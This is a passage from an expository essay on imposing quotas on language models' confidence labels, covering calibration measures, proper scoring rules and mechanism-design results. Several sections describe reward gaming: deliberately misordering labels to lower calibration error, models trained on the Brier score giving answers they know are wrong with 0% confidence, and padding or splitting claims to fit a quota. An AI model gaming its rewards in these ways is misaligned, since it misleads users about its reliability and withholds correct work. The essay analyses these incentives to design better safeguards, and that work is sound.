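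The cut-offs apply only to this batch, but they suggest how much ordering ability a quota needs. Xia and colleagues found average AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.66 on factual questions, which are above both cut-offs, though only just above the second cut-off. Many of the small models that Shen tested would fall below both. One of them, Gemma3-12B, answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.509, so filling a quota in order of that confidence would be nearly the same as filling it at random.

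### Many small errors or a few large ones

The 40/30/30 quota differs from the honest mix by 20 answers, but the best way to meet it changes 40 labels. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, call this a "cascade of lies". In their example, a person has four items of types A, A, B and C, and must report one item of each type from A to D. The person could meet the quota with one false report by calling the second A a D. But they may prefer to call the second A a B, the B a C and the C a D, making three false reports.

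Ball and Kattwinkel also prove a limit on the damage. When a single reporter chooses the labels that suit it best, and would label honestly if the quota matched the true mix,

share of wrong labels ≤ (number of labels − 1) × d

where d is the smallest share of labels that would have to change to turn the honest mix into the quota. In the running example, d is 0.2 and there are three labels, so at most 40% of the labels can be wrong. The 40/30/30 quota reaches that limit exactly. With ten labels instead of three, the same mismatch could make far more labels wrong, up to nine times d, although many would be wrong by only one step.

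For a user who reads labels as probabilities, the cascade is better than moving answers straight from "high" to "low". If the reporter meets the quota by moving 20 answers this way and leaves the rest alone, half as many labels are wrong as in the cascade, but each is wrong by 0.4, and the Brier score penalizes the square of that error. The Brier score is 0.174, which is worse than labelling everything "high", and the AUROC drops to 0.61. The ECE is 0.08 either way, so it can't distinguish small errors spread over more answers from large errors on 20 of the best ones.

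### Quotas that allow perfect calibration

The ECE is the same on both routes because the quota fixes the average label. Under 40/30/30, that average is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.72, no matter which answers get which labels. Shen proves that the ECE is never smaller than the gap between average stated confidence and average accuracy, because the gaps under individual labels add up to at least the overall gap. The average accuracy here is 0.80, so the minimum ECE is 0.08. A developer who roughly knows the model's accuracy can therefore estimate the minimum before the model labels anything.

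A quota thus allows zero calibration error only if its average label equals the average accuracy, but meeting this condition is not sufficient. A quota of 70/10/20 also has an average label of 0.80, but only 60 answers have a 0.9 chance of being right. A reporter who must label 70 answers "high" therefore has to include ten worse ones, and the accuracy under "high" drops below 0.9. If the reporter orders the answers perfectly, the ECE is 0.04.

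*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) gives the full condition. It studies an expert who wants to influence a decision-maker but must pass a calibration test over a long series of forecasts. The paper proves that calibrated forecasts can follow a given distribution only if it is a mean-preserving contraction of the truthful forecasts. A mean-preserving contraction is a distribution produced by merging some values at their weighted average, which keeps the overall average the same and never increases the spread. Conversely, an expert who knows the true chances can produce any such distribution with finitely many values and stay calibrated.

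The 50/50/0 quota meets the condition. The reporter labels 50 of its best answers "high" and the other 50 "medium". The "medium" group has ten answers with a 0.9 chance of being right, 30 with a 0.7 chance and ten with a 0.5 chance, so its average is exactly 0.7. With these three labels, perfect calibration is possible only when "high" covers 50 more answers than "low" and "low" covers at most ten, as in 60/30/10, 55/40/5 and 50/50/0. Any other quota adds some calibration error, and the designer has to know the true mix quite well to choose a quota that avoids this error.

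The 50/50/0 quota has an ECE of zero but a worse Brier score than honest labels (0.150 against 0.142). Its ECE is zero because the ten answers that are too good for "medium" cancel out the ten that are too bad for it. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves more generally that grouping predictions into bins can reduce the apparent calibration error but never increase it, since gaps in opposite directions cancel within a bin. A coarse label works like a wide bin, except that the reporter groups the answers before anyone measures calibration.

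The lost information matters to users. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. It implies that if one calibrated set of judgments is a mean-preserving contraction of another, anyone who maximises expected utility does at least as well with the more spread-out set. For example, a user who checks every answer with less than a 60% chance of being right would check the ten worst answers under honest labels, but no answers under 50/50/0.

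Under a quota, perfect calibration can even require the reporter to give some answers higher confidence than others that are more likely to be correct. In an example that Jain and Perchet use, the chance of rain is 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one, and the two kinds of day are equally common in the long run. Suppose a quota allows only the forecasts "60%" and "40%", each on half of the days. The forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by giving a third of the "60%" forecasts to days with a 20% chance of rain, and a third of the "40%" forecasts to days with an 80% chance. It will then rain on 60% of the "60%" days and 40% of the "40%" days.

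If the forecaster instead gives "60%" to all the days with an 80% chance, the ECE is 0.20. But the Brier score is 0.20, which is better than the scrambled forecasts' 0.24, and the forecasts rank the days perfectly. A developer who rewarded low ECE under this quota would be encouraging the forecaster to mix up high-chance and low-chance days.

### The same quota on harder questions

A quota that fits one batch perfectly may not fit the next. Suppose a designer requires 60% of answers to be labeled 0.9, 30% to be labeled 0.7 and 10% to be labeled 0.5, because those labels matched the answers' chances of being right on past questions. The next 100 questions are harder, and now only 20 answers have a 0.9 chance of being right, 30 have a 0.7 chance and 50 have a 0.5 chance. The average accuracy falls to 0.64, but the quota keeps the average label at 0.80.

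| Labels on the harder batch | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest (20/30/50) | 0 | 0.206 |
| 0.64 on every answer | 0 | 0.230 |
| Quota 60/30/10, perfect ordering | 0.16 | 0.246 |
| All "high" | 0.26 | 0.298 |

The ECE under the quota rises from 0 to 0.16, which is the full difference between the average label and the average accuracy. Of the 60 answers labelled "high", only 44 are right. The quota still does better than labelling everything "high", but it now does worse than labelling every answer with the average accuracy, even though the reporter sorts the answers perfectly. The quota also stops an honest reporter from marking half of the answers "low", which would have warned the user.

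Even without a quota, models' stated confidence barely follows their accuracy. In Shen's tests, accuracy ranged from 22.4% to 91.8%, but the median stated confidence for every model on every set of questions was between 80% and 100%. An exact quota would fix the average confidence by rule. The average might be set at a better level, but it would respond no better to changes in difficulty.

This problem arises wherever one quota covers different groups. Ball and Kattwinkel discuss a regulator who limits the share of patients to whom a doctor may prescribe opioids, although some doctors have more patients who need them. They calculate that if a doctor has many patients and the quota understates the need by one percentage point, fewer than 2% of those patients will get the wrong medication. The possible error grows in proportion to the gap between the quota and the need. They also prove that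 no other rule that links a person's reports together can guarantee a smaller error, so a more elaborate quota can't make up for not knowing the true proportions.

The designer could instead apply the quota over a longer period. If the ordinary and harder batches are combined into one batch of 200 answers, the honest mix is 80 "high", 60 "medium" and 60 "low". This matches a 40/30/30 quota exactly, so an honest reporter wouldn't have to change any labels. Applying the same quota to each batch separately produces an ECE of 0.08 in both, from underconfidence in the first and overconfidence in the second. Pooling those results afterwards would give an ECE of only 0.04, because some of the errors cancel. Anyone testing a quota across questions of varying difficulty should therefore measure calibration at each level of difficulty as well as overall.

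A cap is safer than an exact quota when questions may get harder. If the rule is "at most 60 high labels", an honest reporter facing the harder batch can label 20 answers "high" and the other answers correctly, for an ECE of zero. The cap causes errors only when the questions get easier. If 80 answers deserved "high", 20 of them would have to be labeled "medium", which would add 0.04 to the ECE. For most uses, that is the better kind of error because it leads users to check good answers rather than trust bad ones. But a cap of 60 does little to restrain a bunched reporter on the harder batch, since the reporter can still label 60 answers "high" when only 20 deserve it.

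### Fixing the shares but learning the values

A quota on labels with fixed meanings specifies both how many answers get each label and what accuracy the label claims. Equal-mass binning, a recalibration method that Zadrozny and Elkan introduced in 2001, fixes only the shares. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, describe how it works:

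1. Take a set of cases with known outcomes, and sort them by the model's score.
2. Choose cut-offs that divide the cases into bins of equal size.
3. Give each bin a value equal to the share of its cases that had the predicted outcome.
4. For a new case, find the bin that its score falls into, and report that bin's value.

In the running example, learning the values means keeping the shares at 40/30/30 but replacing 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 with each label's actual accuracy under perfect ordering, which is 0.90, 0.83 and 0.63. This lowers the ECE from 0.08 to zero and the Brier score from 0.158 to 0.147. Two thirds of the increase in Brier score from the wrong quota came from the numbers attached to the labels. The remaining third is lost resolution, which no choice of numbers can restore.

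Learned values also protect against poor ordering. If the reporter fills the 40/30/30 quota at random, all three labels are right 80% of the time, so each gets the value 0.80, and the Brier score is 0.160 instead of 0.194. Readers can't use these labels to choose between answers, but they aren't misled by them.

Even the shares matter less when there are enough bins. Dividing the 100 sorted answers into ten bins of ten would give six bins with an expected accuracy of 0.9, three with 0.7 and one with 0.5. These equal shares would recover the honest labels completely, even though the honest shares are 60/30/10. In practice, ten answers are far too few to estimate a bin's accuracy. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* describes the trade-off in measuring calibration. Too few bins hide errors that cancel out, while too many leave so little data in each bin that chance obscures the errors.

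Gupta and Ramdas prove that equal-mass binning is approximately calibrated for any data distribution, given enough cases in each bin. Earlier guarantees required one set of cases to choose the cut-offs and another to learn the values. One such guarantee required about 17,500 cases for ten bins to ensure that reported values were within 0.1 of the true frequency at least 90% of the time. Using the same cases for both steps works better. With 1,000 cases from a data set on credit defaults, the reported value was within 0.05 of the estimated true frequency about 79% of the time, compared with 63% when they split the data.

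Equal-mass binning also differs from a quota when the questions change, because only the cases used to set the cut-offs have to be split equally among the bins. New cases can fall into them in any proportion. If the cut-offs separate the three levels of belief in the running example, 20 answers from the harder batch would fall into the 0.9 bins, 30 into the 0.7 bins and 50 into the 0.5 bins, and the ECE would stay at zero. A quota would keep the shares at 60/30/10 and produce an ECE of 0.16.

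This advantage depends on the model's scores falling when its answers get worse. The guarantee Gupta and Ramdas prove assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. The confidence labels of current language models also change little with difficulty. If a model writes "95" as often on hard questions as on easy ones, fixed cut-offs will assign its answers to hard questions a confidence that matches its accuracy on easy ones.

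Bunched scores cause another problem, because no cut-off can divide answers that have the same score. In Dai and Wang's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave most of its answers a confidence of exactly 100. Such ties also make it harder to measure calibration with equal-mass bins, which *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found generally less biased than equal-width bins. Developers who can see the probabilities the model gave to the digits of its written confidence, as Merdjanovska and colleagues could, can use them to break the ties.

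If a model labels many answers "100" despite being more confident in some than others, a quota could reveal those differences by making it choose which answers deserve a lower label. The developer could then ignore each label's stated number and measure its accuracy on answers already checked. The quota would not need to match the true mix of more and less reliable answers, but the model would have to choose among its tied answers better than chance.

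## Does a reporter rewarded for accuracy stay honest under a quota?

The calculations so far mostly assume that the reporter fills a quota as accurately as it can. Whether it does so depends on the score it is trying to improve. Under the Brier score, or any other strictly proper scoring rule, the reporter does best by giving higher labels to the answers it thinks are more likely to be right, although some labels will still misstate how likely those answers are to be right. If it is rewarded for low calibration error instead, it can gain by giving high labels to answers it knows are wrong.

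Under a proper scoring rule, honest labels earn the best expected score, but a quota can forbid them. Under the 40/30/30 quota, only 40 of the 60 answers that deserve "high" can be labeled "high". The definition of a proper rule doesn't determine which of the permitted labelings then scores best.

### Why the order stays honest

Let C(p, b) be the expected penalty for putting label p on an answer when the reporter's belief is b. Take a higher label h and a lower label l. The benefit of using the higher one is

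G(b) = C(l, b) − C(h, b)

1. C(p, b) is the penalty if the answer is right, weighted by b, plus the penalty if it is wrong, weighted by 1 − b. So G is a straight line in b.
2. Under a strictly proper rule, a reporter with belief l does best with label l, so G(l) is negative. A reporter with belief h does best with label h, so G(h) is positive.
3. A straight line that is negative at l and positive at the larger value h must slope upwards. The benefit of the higher label therefore grows with belief.
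4. Now suppose two answers are out of order: the one with the higher belief b₁ has label l, and the one with the lower belief b₂ has label h. Swapping their labels changes the expected total penalty by G(b₂) − G(b₁), which is negative.

The swap lowers the penalty and leaves the number of each label unchanged, so the quota still holds. A reporter can improve any labelling that contains such a pair, so its best labelling contains none.

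For the Brier score, the slope of G is 2(h − l), which gives the swap formula derived earlier. The proof extends that result to every strictly proper rule. It also covers caps, floors and penalties for missing the target shares, because a swap doesn't affect the shares. The answers don't have to be independent, because the expected total penalty is the sum of the expected penalties even when two answers rest on the same fact.

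The same straight line explains why a displaced answer does better with a nearby label. If an answer with belief 0.9 can't be "high", then "medium" worsens its expected score less than "low" does. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) calls this property order-sensitivity, meaning that a forecast between the truth and another forecast has an expected score between theirs.

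The proof assumes that the reporter cares only about its expected score. That reasonably describes a model trained on average reward, but a person paid by score might accept a worse average for a safer result. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) shows that if a rule keeps reporters honest at every degree of risk aversion, all the reports strictly between 0 and 1 can lead to at most two different payment schemes. That is too few to reward a precise probability.

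### A quota works like a fee on labels

Under a quota, the reporter behaves as it would if it could use any label freely but incurred a penalty for some of them. In the running example, with the 40/30/30 quota and the Brier score, the penalties are 0.08 for "high", 0.04 for "medium" and zero for "low". Each cell below is the label's penalty plus the squared distance between belief and label.

| Belief | "High" (0.9) | "Medium" (0.7) | "Low" (0.5) |
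|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (60 answers) | 0 + 0.08 = **0.08** | 0.04 + 0.04 = **0.08** | 0.16 + 0 = 0.16 |
| 0.7 (30 answers) | 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12 | 0 + 0.04 = **0.04** | 0.04 + 0 = **0.04** |
| 0.5 (10 answers) | 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24 | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 | 0 + 0 = **0** |

The best labels for each belief are in bold. An answer with belief 0.9 does equally well as "high" or "medium", and one with belief 0.7 does equally well as "medium" or "low". The relabelling described earlier, which moves 20 answers from each of the top two labels to the next one down, therefore gives every answer one of its best labels.

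No labelling that meets the quota does better. Every such labelling incurs the same total in fees, 40 × 0.08 + 30 × 0.04, or 4.4, so the fees don't affect which one is best. With fees included, the lowest possible total for the batch is 60 × 0.08 + 30 × 0.04, or 6.0. Subtracting the 4.4 leaves 1.6 over 100 answers, or 0.016 per answer, which is the increase in the Brier score found earlier.

These fees are hypothetical and measure how badly the quota's limits fit the batch. If the designer allowed 41 "high" labels and 29 "low" ones, the total squared error would fall by 0.08, the difference between the two fees. A 60/30/10 quota would fit the batch exactly, so all the fees could be zero. Only the differences between fees matter, because adding the same amount to all three wouldn't change any choice.

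The fees also move the cut-offs at which the reporter changes label. Writing f for a label's fee, the cut-off between a higher label h and a lower label l is

(h + l)/2 + (f_h − f_l) / (2(h − l))

The fees raise the cut-off between "medium" and "high" from 0.8 to 0.9, and the one between "low" and "medium" from 0.6 to 0.7. A user who knows about the quota can infer from a "high" label that the reporter's belief is at least 0.9. A "low" label is harder to interpret, because it now covers beliefs up to 0.7.

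*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proved the no-fee case for language models. It trained models with a Brier penalty averaged over the possible confidence numbers, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. The penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to its true chance of being right. On multi-step reasoning questions, the training cut the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.480 to 0.041. If a developer added a quota to this training, the ideal model would instead pick the number with the smallest total of squared distance from the true chance and the quota's fee.

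A quota changes the reporter's labels only if the penalty for missing the target shares is strong enough. With the penalty λ · Σ (actual share − target share)² introduced earlier, the marginal fee on a label is 2λ times the excess of its share over the target. Under honest labelling, "high" exceeds its target by 0.2 and "medium" is on target, so their fees differ by 0.4λ. Moving an answer from "high" to "medium" lowers the accuracy reward by 0.04, so the reporter leaves every label unchanged if λ is below 0.1. At λ = 0.2, the high/medium/low shares become 50/30/20, and at λ = 1 they become 42/30/28. A developer who set λ below 0.1 might wrongly conclude that quotas have no effect.

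### When the reward is low calibration error

How much an answer adds to the ECE depends on which other answers share its label, so the ECE isn't a sum of separate penalties for each answer. The swap argument therefore doesn't apply, and under a quota the conclusion can reverse.

Suppose a reporter has ten answers and knows which five are right. A quota requires it to label five answers "80%" and five "20%". If it ranks them honestly, it labels the right answers "80%" and the wrong ones "20%". It could also swap the labels of one right and one wrong answer, or of two such pairs.

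| Pairs swapped | Accuracy under "80%" | Accuracy under "20%" | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest order) | 100% | 0% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| One | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Two | 60% | 40% | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.6 |

Honest order puts every right answer under "80%" and every wrong answer under "20%", but it has an ECE of 0.2 because the labels understate how sure the reporter is. If the reporter swaps one pair, four of the five answers under "80%" are right and one of the five under "20%" is. The labels are then perfectly calibrated, although the reporter has knowingly put a wrong answer under "80%" and a right one under "20%", and the Brier score is four times as high as in honest order. Swapping two pairs brings the ECE back to 0.2.

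Jain and Perchet's rain forecaster faced the same conflict with uncertain outcomes. The incentive is plainer when the reporter knows which answers are right, because only then can it reliably put exactly one wrong answer under "80%". The reward encourages it to use its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones to mislead the user. Without the quota, it could write "100%" for right answers and "0%" for wrong ones, and have an ECE of zero without misleading anyone.

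Some developers train models with rewards that aren't proper. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that penalises the absolute difference between a model's confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy. Adding a quota to such a reward would be riskier than adding one to the Brier score, because the user would lose the protection of the ordering proof.

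### Calibration measures that reward honesty

Researchers have tried to design calibration measures that don't reward misreporting. They call a measure truthful if a reporter who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error by reporting them. The results depend on whether the reporter sees outcomes as it goes along.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) studies the sequential setting, in which the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next prediction. Its example of gaming repeats three events in order: a fair coin flip, a certain 0 and a certain 1. An honest forecaster predicts 1/2, 0 and 1. Over many repetitions, the flips rarely come out exactly even, so this forecaster has some calibration error.

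A strategic forecaster can remove this calibration error. It first predicts 1/2 for the coin flip. If the flip gives 1, it also predicts 1/2 for the next event, which it knows will be 0. If the flip gives 0, it predicts 0 for the next event and 1/2 for the last one, which it knows will be 1. In every block, it therefore predicts 1/2 for one event that turns out to be 0 and one that turns out to be 1. Over ten blocks, the expected ECE falls from about 0.04 to zero, but the expected Brier score doubles from 0.083 to 0.167.

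Proper scoring rules are truthful, but Haghtalab and colleagues don't consider them satisfactory calibration measures. They want a measure to be complete, meaning that accurate probabilities have an average error that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, and sound, meaning that systematically wrong probabilities don't. The Brier score isn't complete, because a forecaster who correctly gives 1/2 to every fair coin flip always scores 0.25. They instead calculate a smoothed calibration error on a random subset of the predictions. The forecaster doesn't know which past imbalances between forecasts and outcomes will count, so it gains little by compensating for them. Honest forecasts have an error within a constant factor of the lowest achievable.

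The batch setting, in which the reporter makes all its reports before seeing any outcome, is closer to a quota on a set of finished answers. Here Hartline and colleagues constructed the first perfectly truthful measure in 2025, the averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB:

1. Pick a random threshold between 0 and 1, and split the reports into those below it and those at or above it.
2. In each of the two bins, add up the differences between report and outcome, and square the total.
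3. Add the two squares, and divide by the square of the number of reports.
4. Average the result over all thresholds.

The expected error, as measured by ATB, has two parts. One is the distance between the reports and the true probabilities, which is zero for honest reports. The other comes from the randomness of the outcomes, which the reporter can't affect. Honest reports therefore give the lowest expected error.

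This guarantee does not hold under a quota. In the ten-answer example, ATB is 0.012 for the honest order and zero after one swap, so it rewards the same misordering as the ECE. The theorem compares honest reports with all others, but the honest reports here would be "100%" and "0%", which the quota forbids. A truthful measure can score honest reports best and still rank the remaining options badly. Strictly proper rules avoid this because they score each answer separately, and the ordering proof relies on this.

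Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, proved that no complete and sound measure can match ATB's perfect truthfulness in the sequential setting, even when the outcomes are independent of one another. In one of their examples, a run of fair coin flips is followed by an equally long run of outcomes that are certain to be 1. On rare occasions, every flip gives 0. An honest forecaster will then look badly calibrated, because it predicted 1/2 for the flips and must predict 1 for the rest. It would look perfectly calibrated if it kept predicting 1/2.

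The practical damage is small, since 20 flips all come up 0 less than once in a million runs. Gokul and colleagues also construct complete and sound measures under which the advantage of misreporting shrinks almost exponentially as the sequence gets longer. Their impossibility result is therefore not a serious objection to measuring calibration one answer at a time. The result also doesn't involve a quota, which can create a large incentive to misreport in a batch of only ten answers.

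Usefulness to decision-makers can also conflict with truthfulness. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) again considers the sequential setting and studies measures that limit how much anyone could regret acting on the forecasts. It proves that no complete measure with this property is truthful in general. One existing measure of this type encourages forecasters to hedge by exaggerating their uncertainty. The conflict largely disappears if small random disturbances affect the true probabilities, as they might in practice.

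### Choosing answers to suit the labels

All of these results assume that the reporter can't influence the events. A weather forecaster can't change whether it rains, but a language model chooses the answer as well as the label, so it has some control over whether the label turns out to be right.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, show that a measure that is truthful for yes-or-no predictions can stop being truthful when the reporter also chooses which answer to give. Suppose each of n questions has ten options, and the most likely one has a 50% chance of being right. An honest reporter picks that option with 50% confidence, and its expected error is 0.25/n. A reporter that picks an option with a 10% chance, and reports 10%, has an expected error of only 0.09/n. Both are calibrated, but the second has a lower error because the outcomes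 of unlikely answers vary less. Lu and colleagues restore truthfulness by adding the share of wrong answers, divided by n, to the measure.

The Brier score has the same weakness. An answer honestly labelled with confidence b has an expected penalty of b(1 − b), so a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and labelling it "0%". Tan and colleagues found that models learn to do this. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics problems, and it solved 95.4% of the easy ones when rewarded for correctness alone, but 0.03% when the Brier score was the only reward. Some of their models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

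A quota can add a motive of its own. If it forces label p onto an answer with belief b, the expected Brier penalty is

p² + b(1 − 2p)

For any label below 50%, this penalty rises with the chance that the answer is right. Suppose the reporter has run out of high labels and must put "20%" on an answer that has a 0.9 chance of being right. The expected penalty is 0.58, but deliberately replacing the answer with a wrong one reduces it to 0.04. In the running example, the lowest label is 50%, where the penalty is 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong, so the reporter would have no reason to spoil an answer. Keeping every label at or above 50% is a simple safeguard, though it would leave the reporter with no honest label for answers that are probably wrong.

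A better safeguard is to reward correctness as well. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give a model one point for a right answer and subtract the Brier penalty. If the model believes its answer has probability b of being right, an honest report has an expected reward of b², so the model earns the most by giving its most likely answer and labeling it honestly. On questions that require combining several documents, this reward reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.03, from 0.37 under training for correctness alone. Accuracy barely changed, at 62.1% with this reward and 63.0% under training for correctness alone.

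The same reward works under a quota. With a forced label p, the expected reward is

2pb − p²

which rises with b for every label above zero. The reporter never gains by spoiling an answer, although being right is worth much less under a low label: 0.4 points at "20%", compared with 1.8 at "90%". A reporter with limited time would put its effort into the answers it planned to label "high".

When Tan and colleagues doubled the weight on the Brier penalty, a model without a quota could earn more reward by answering wrongly whenever its chance of being right was below one half. Compared with training for correctness alone, accuracy on a set of questions with some of the sources removed fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easy questions and from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hard ones. The proportional drop was larger on the hard questions, where the model was less likely to be right.

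*Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two goals in another way. Its model states its confidence before answering. Training rewards the words stating confidence for calibration and the words of the answer for correctness, so that the model can't improve its calibration by refusing or being evasive.

### Padding and splitting claims

When a model writes a long text and labels each claim in it, the model also controls how many claims there are. A quota sets the share of claims that get each label, so the model can meet the quota by changing the claims instead of the labels.

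Suppose a text makes ten claims, eight with a 0.9 chance of being right and two with a 0.5 chance. A quota requires half the labels to be "90%" and half to be "50%". The model would have to label three of its 0.9 claims "50%", which gives an ECE of 0.12 and a Brier score of 0.17. If it instead added six guesses with even odds, it would have eight claims of each kind and could label all sixteen honestly. The ECE would fall to zero and the Brier score would stay at 0.17. Neither measure would account for the reader having to get through six extra guesses that are no better than chance.

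Splitting works in the opposite case. If two claims have a 0.9 chance of being right and eight have a 0.5 chance, the same quota forces the model to label three doubtful claims "90%". Each of the two good claims might combine several facts, such as a person's name, profession, birthplace and year of birth. Splitting each into four parts gives eight claims, and if the parts of a claim are right or wrong together, each part still has a 0.9 chance of being right. The ECE falls from 0.12 to zero and the Brier score from 0.27 to 0.17, although the text contains the same information.

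No one seems to have tested whether models do this under a quota, but similar tricks work on a related measure. *Core* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined factual precision, the share of a text's claims that a checker can verify. It found that models trained to produce obvious or repetitive text could easily score over 80% without conveying anything of substance. One model, asked to repeat an obvious fact about a footballer, wrote that he was a professional football player, was part of a squad and played in a league.

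Before scoring, the proposed remedy drops any claim that follows from another claim it keeps, and gives more weight to claims that are hard to guess from trivial facts, such as the subject being a person. It also handles a model that lists every possibility, for example by claiming both that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails. Under a quota, a model could easily use such pairs to produce perfectly calibrated "50%" labels.

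A filter still depends on how someone divides the text into claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) applied several methods of division to the same biographies, and both the number of claims and the factual precision changed with the method. The same text could therefore meet a quota under one method and break it under another. A designer can avoid most of this problem by applying quotas only to a fixed list of questions, or by having someone other than the model divide the text into claims before the model labels them. If the model is given the quota before it writes, though, it can still add guesses to the text.

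## Can a quota correct a reporter who wants to look confident?

A quota can do little good for a reporter rewarded only for accuracy, because that reporter has no reason to exaggerate. The theoretical case for quotas is strongest when the reporter also gains from giving high labels. A consultant may win more work by sounding sure, and a language model may have learned in training that people prefer confident answers. A model "wants" to look confident only in the sense that higher labels earn it more reward.

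### Rationing exaggeration

The theory comes from voting, where people can exaggerate how much they care. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, imagine two people choosing between options a and b. Each person's preference is −2, −1, 1 or 2, all equally likely. The sign shows which option they prefer, and the size shows how strongly. Ideally, the option with the larger total support would win, with ties broken by a coin flip.

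If one person's preference is −2 and the other's is 1, option a should win. But nobody can check these numbers, so the second person can claim a 2 and get a coin flip instead of losing. Everyone therefore claims to care strongly, and the best rule that works despite this exaggeration is an ordinary vote, with a coin flip when the two disagree.

Now suppose the two people face two such decisions, and each may claim a strong preference on only one. Exaggerating on one decision leaves no strong claim for the other, so each person does best to make the claim on the decision they care about more. With more decisions, Jackson and Sonnenschein require each person to report each of −2, −1, 1 and 2 on a quarter of them, to match the known odds. A person who swapped the reports for a true 1 and a true 2 would win more often on the decision that matters less to them and less often on the one that matters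 more.

People must still lie when their preferences don't match the budget. Someone facing 100 decisions will rarely have exactly 25 preferences of each kind, so on average at least 7% of their reports must be false. With 10,000 decisions, that minimum falls to about 0.7%.

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove a general version for any finite set of options and preferences. There is an equilibrium in which people report as truthfully as their budgets allow, and its outcomes approach the intended ones as the number of linked decisions grows. The method needs no payments. A person who reports as truthfully as the budget allows also gets close to the intended average benefit, whatever the others do.

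The proof assumes that the designer knows how often each preference occurs, that preferences are independent across people and decisions, and that the benefits of separate decisions add up. The intended rule must also be efficient, meaning that no other rule would make someone better off on average without making someone else worse off. A model's answers can easily violate the independence assumption, because one difficult topic can make many answers doubtful. Adding more answers on that topic won't bring the true share of doubtful answers closer to the quota.

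### Why a general taste for high labels cancels

The same reasoning applies to confidence labels. Let t(p) be the reporter's reward for using label p, whichever answer it is on, and let c be the weight on accuracy. For an answer with belief b, the reporter's net reward is

t(p) − c(p − b)²

The second term is the part of the expected Brier penalty that depends on the label. Over a batch, the total is

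Σ t(p) − c · Σ (p − b)²

1. The quota fixes how many answers get each label, so Σ t(p) is the same for every labelling that meets it.
2. The reporter can therefore raise its total only by reducing the squared distances between labels and beliefs.
3. By the ordering proof in the previous section, those distances are smallest when the labels follow the order of the beliefs.

In the running example, suppose the taste for high labels is t(p) = k · p. The reporter then gains 0.2k by moving an answer up one label. If the lower label was honest, it also loses 0.04c in accuracy, so it starts to exaggerate when k exceeds 0.2c. Once k exceeds 0.6c, it labels all 100 answers "high". Under a 60/30/10 quota, the same reporter gives honest labels, and its Brier score improves from 0.170 to 0.142.

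Without a quota, the designer could get the same honest labels by making c more than five times k, but would need a rough idea of k's size. With an exact quota that fits the batch, any positive c is enough. The designer also doesn't need to know whether the reporter prefers confident or modest labels, because either preference cancels in the same way.

If c is zero, however, every labelling that meets the quota earns the same reward, and the reporter has no reason to put the labels in order. A very small c could also fail in practice, because a model trained on noisy rewards may never pick up the tiny advantage of ordering its answers correctly.

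Replacing the exact quota with a penalty for missing the target also weakens the result, because a reporter with a strong enough taste for looking confident will accept the penalty and exceed the target. Suppose k and c are both 1 and the penalty is λ · Σ (actual share − target share)² with λ = 1. The reporter then chooses shares of 68/30/2 instead of the target 60/30/10. Doubling λ halves the excess, so to choose λ the designer again needs to know roughly how strong the taste is.

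### Quotas on the user's decisions

A quota can also apply to what the user does with the labels. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* considers an adviser who shares the decision-maker's aims but also cares how often each action is taken. For example, a chief executive who must cut staff may rely on division managers to evaluate their employees. If the executive commits to dismissing 10% of each division whatever the evaluations show, a manager who wants a large team can't save jobs by inflating the ratings. The ratings affect only who leaves, so the manager does best to make them informative.

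A user of a language model could similarly commit to checking the 20 answers out of 100 with the lowest confidence labels, however high those labels are. Raising every label by the same amount would not reduce the number of checks. This approach requires no quota on the labels, but the user needs a way to choose among tied answers.

*Managing Persuasion Robustly* lists, among the cases that fit its assumptions, a generative AI agent whose training rewards depend on the style of its output. It proves that a quota rule gives the best worst-case guarantee when the decision-maker doesn't know the adviser's bias or what evidence the adviser can supply. A decision-maker who instead takes the best action for whatever evidence arrives can lose the entire value of full information, because an adviser who prefers the action the decision-maker would take without evidence will reveal nothing.

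The drawback of the guarantee is that a fixed share of actions will sometimes be the wrong share. A user who always checks 20 answers will check too few in a bad batch and too many in a good one. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that a quota is best against a typical adviser. And it assumes that the adviser commits to a method of producing evidence and follows it, whereas a model can choose each label as it goes.

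### Do people respond as the theory predicts?

In *Mechanisms for Efficient Voting with Private Information about Preferences*, Engelmann and Grimm (2008) tested Jackson and Sonnenschein's budget in a laboratory. In each of 40 rounds, a computer paired participants who disagreed about a joint project. Winning was worth 60 pence to a participant with a strong preference and 30 pence to one with a weak preference. The two strengths were equally likely, and each participant knew only their own. Both participants then reported "strong" or "weak". The stronger report won, and a coin flip settled ties.

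One group of 24 people could report whatever they liked. Another 24 could report "strong" at most 20 times in the 40 rounds.

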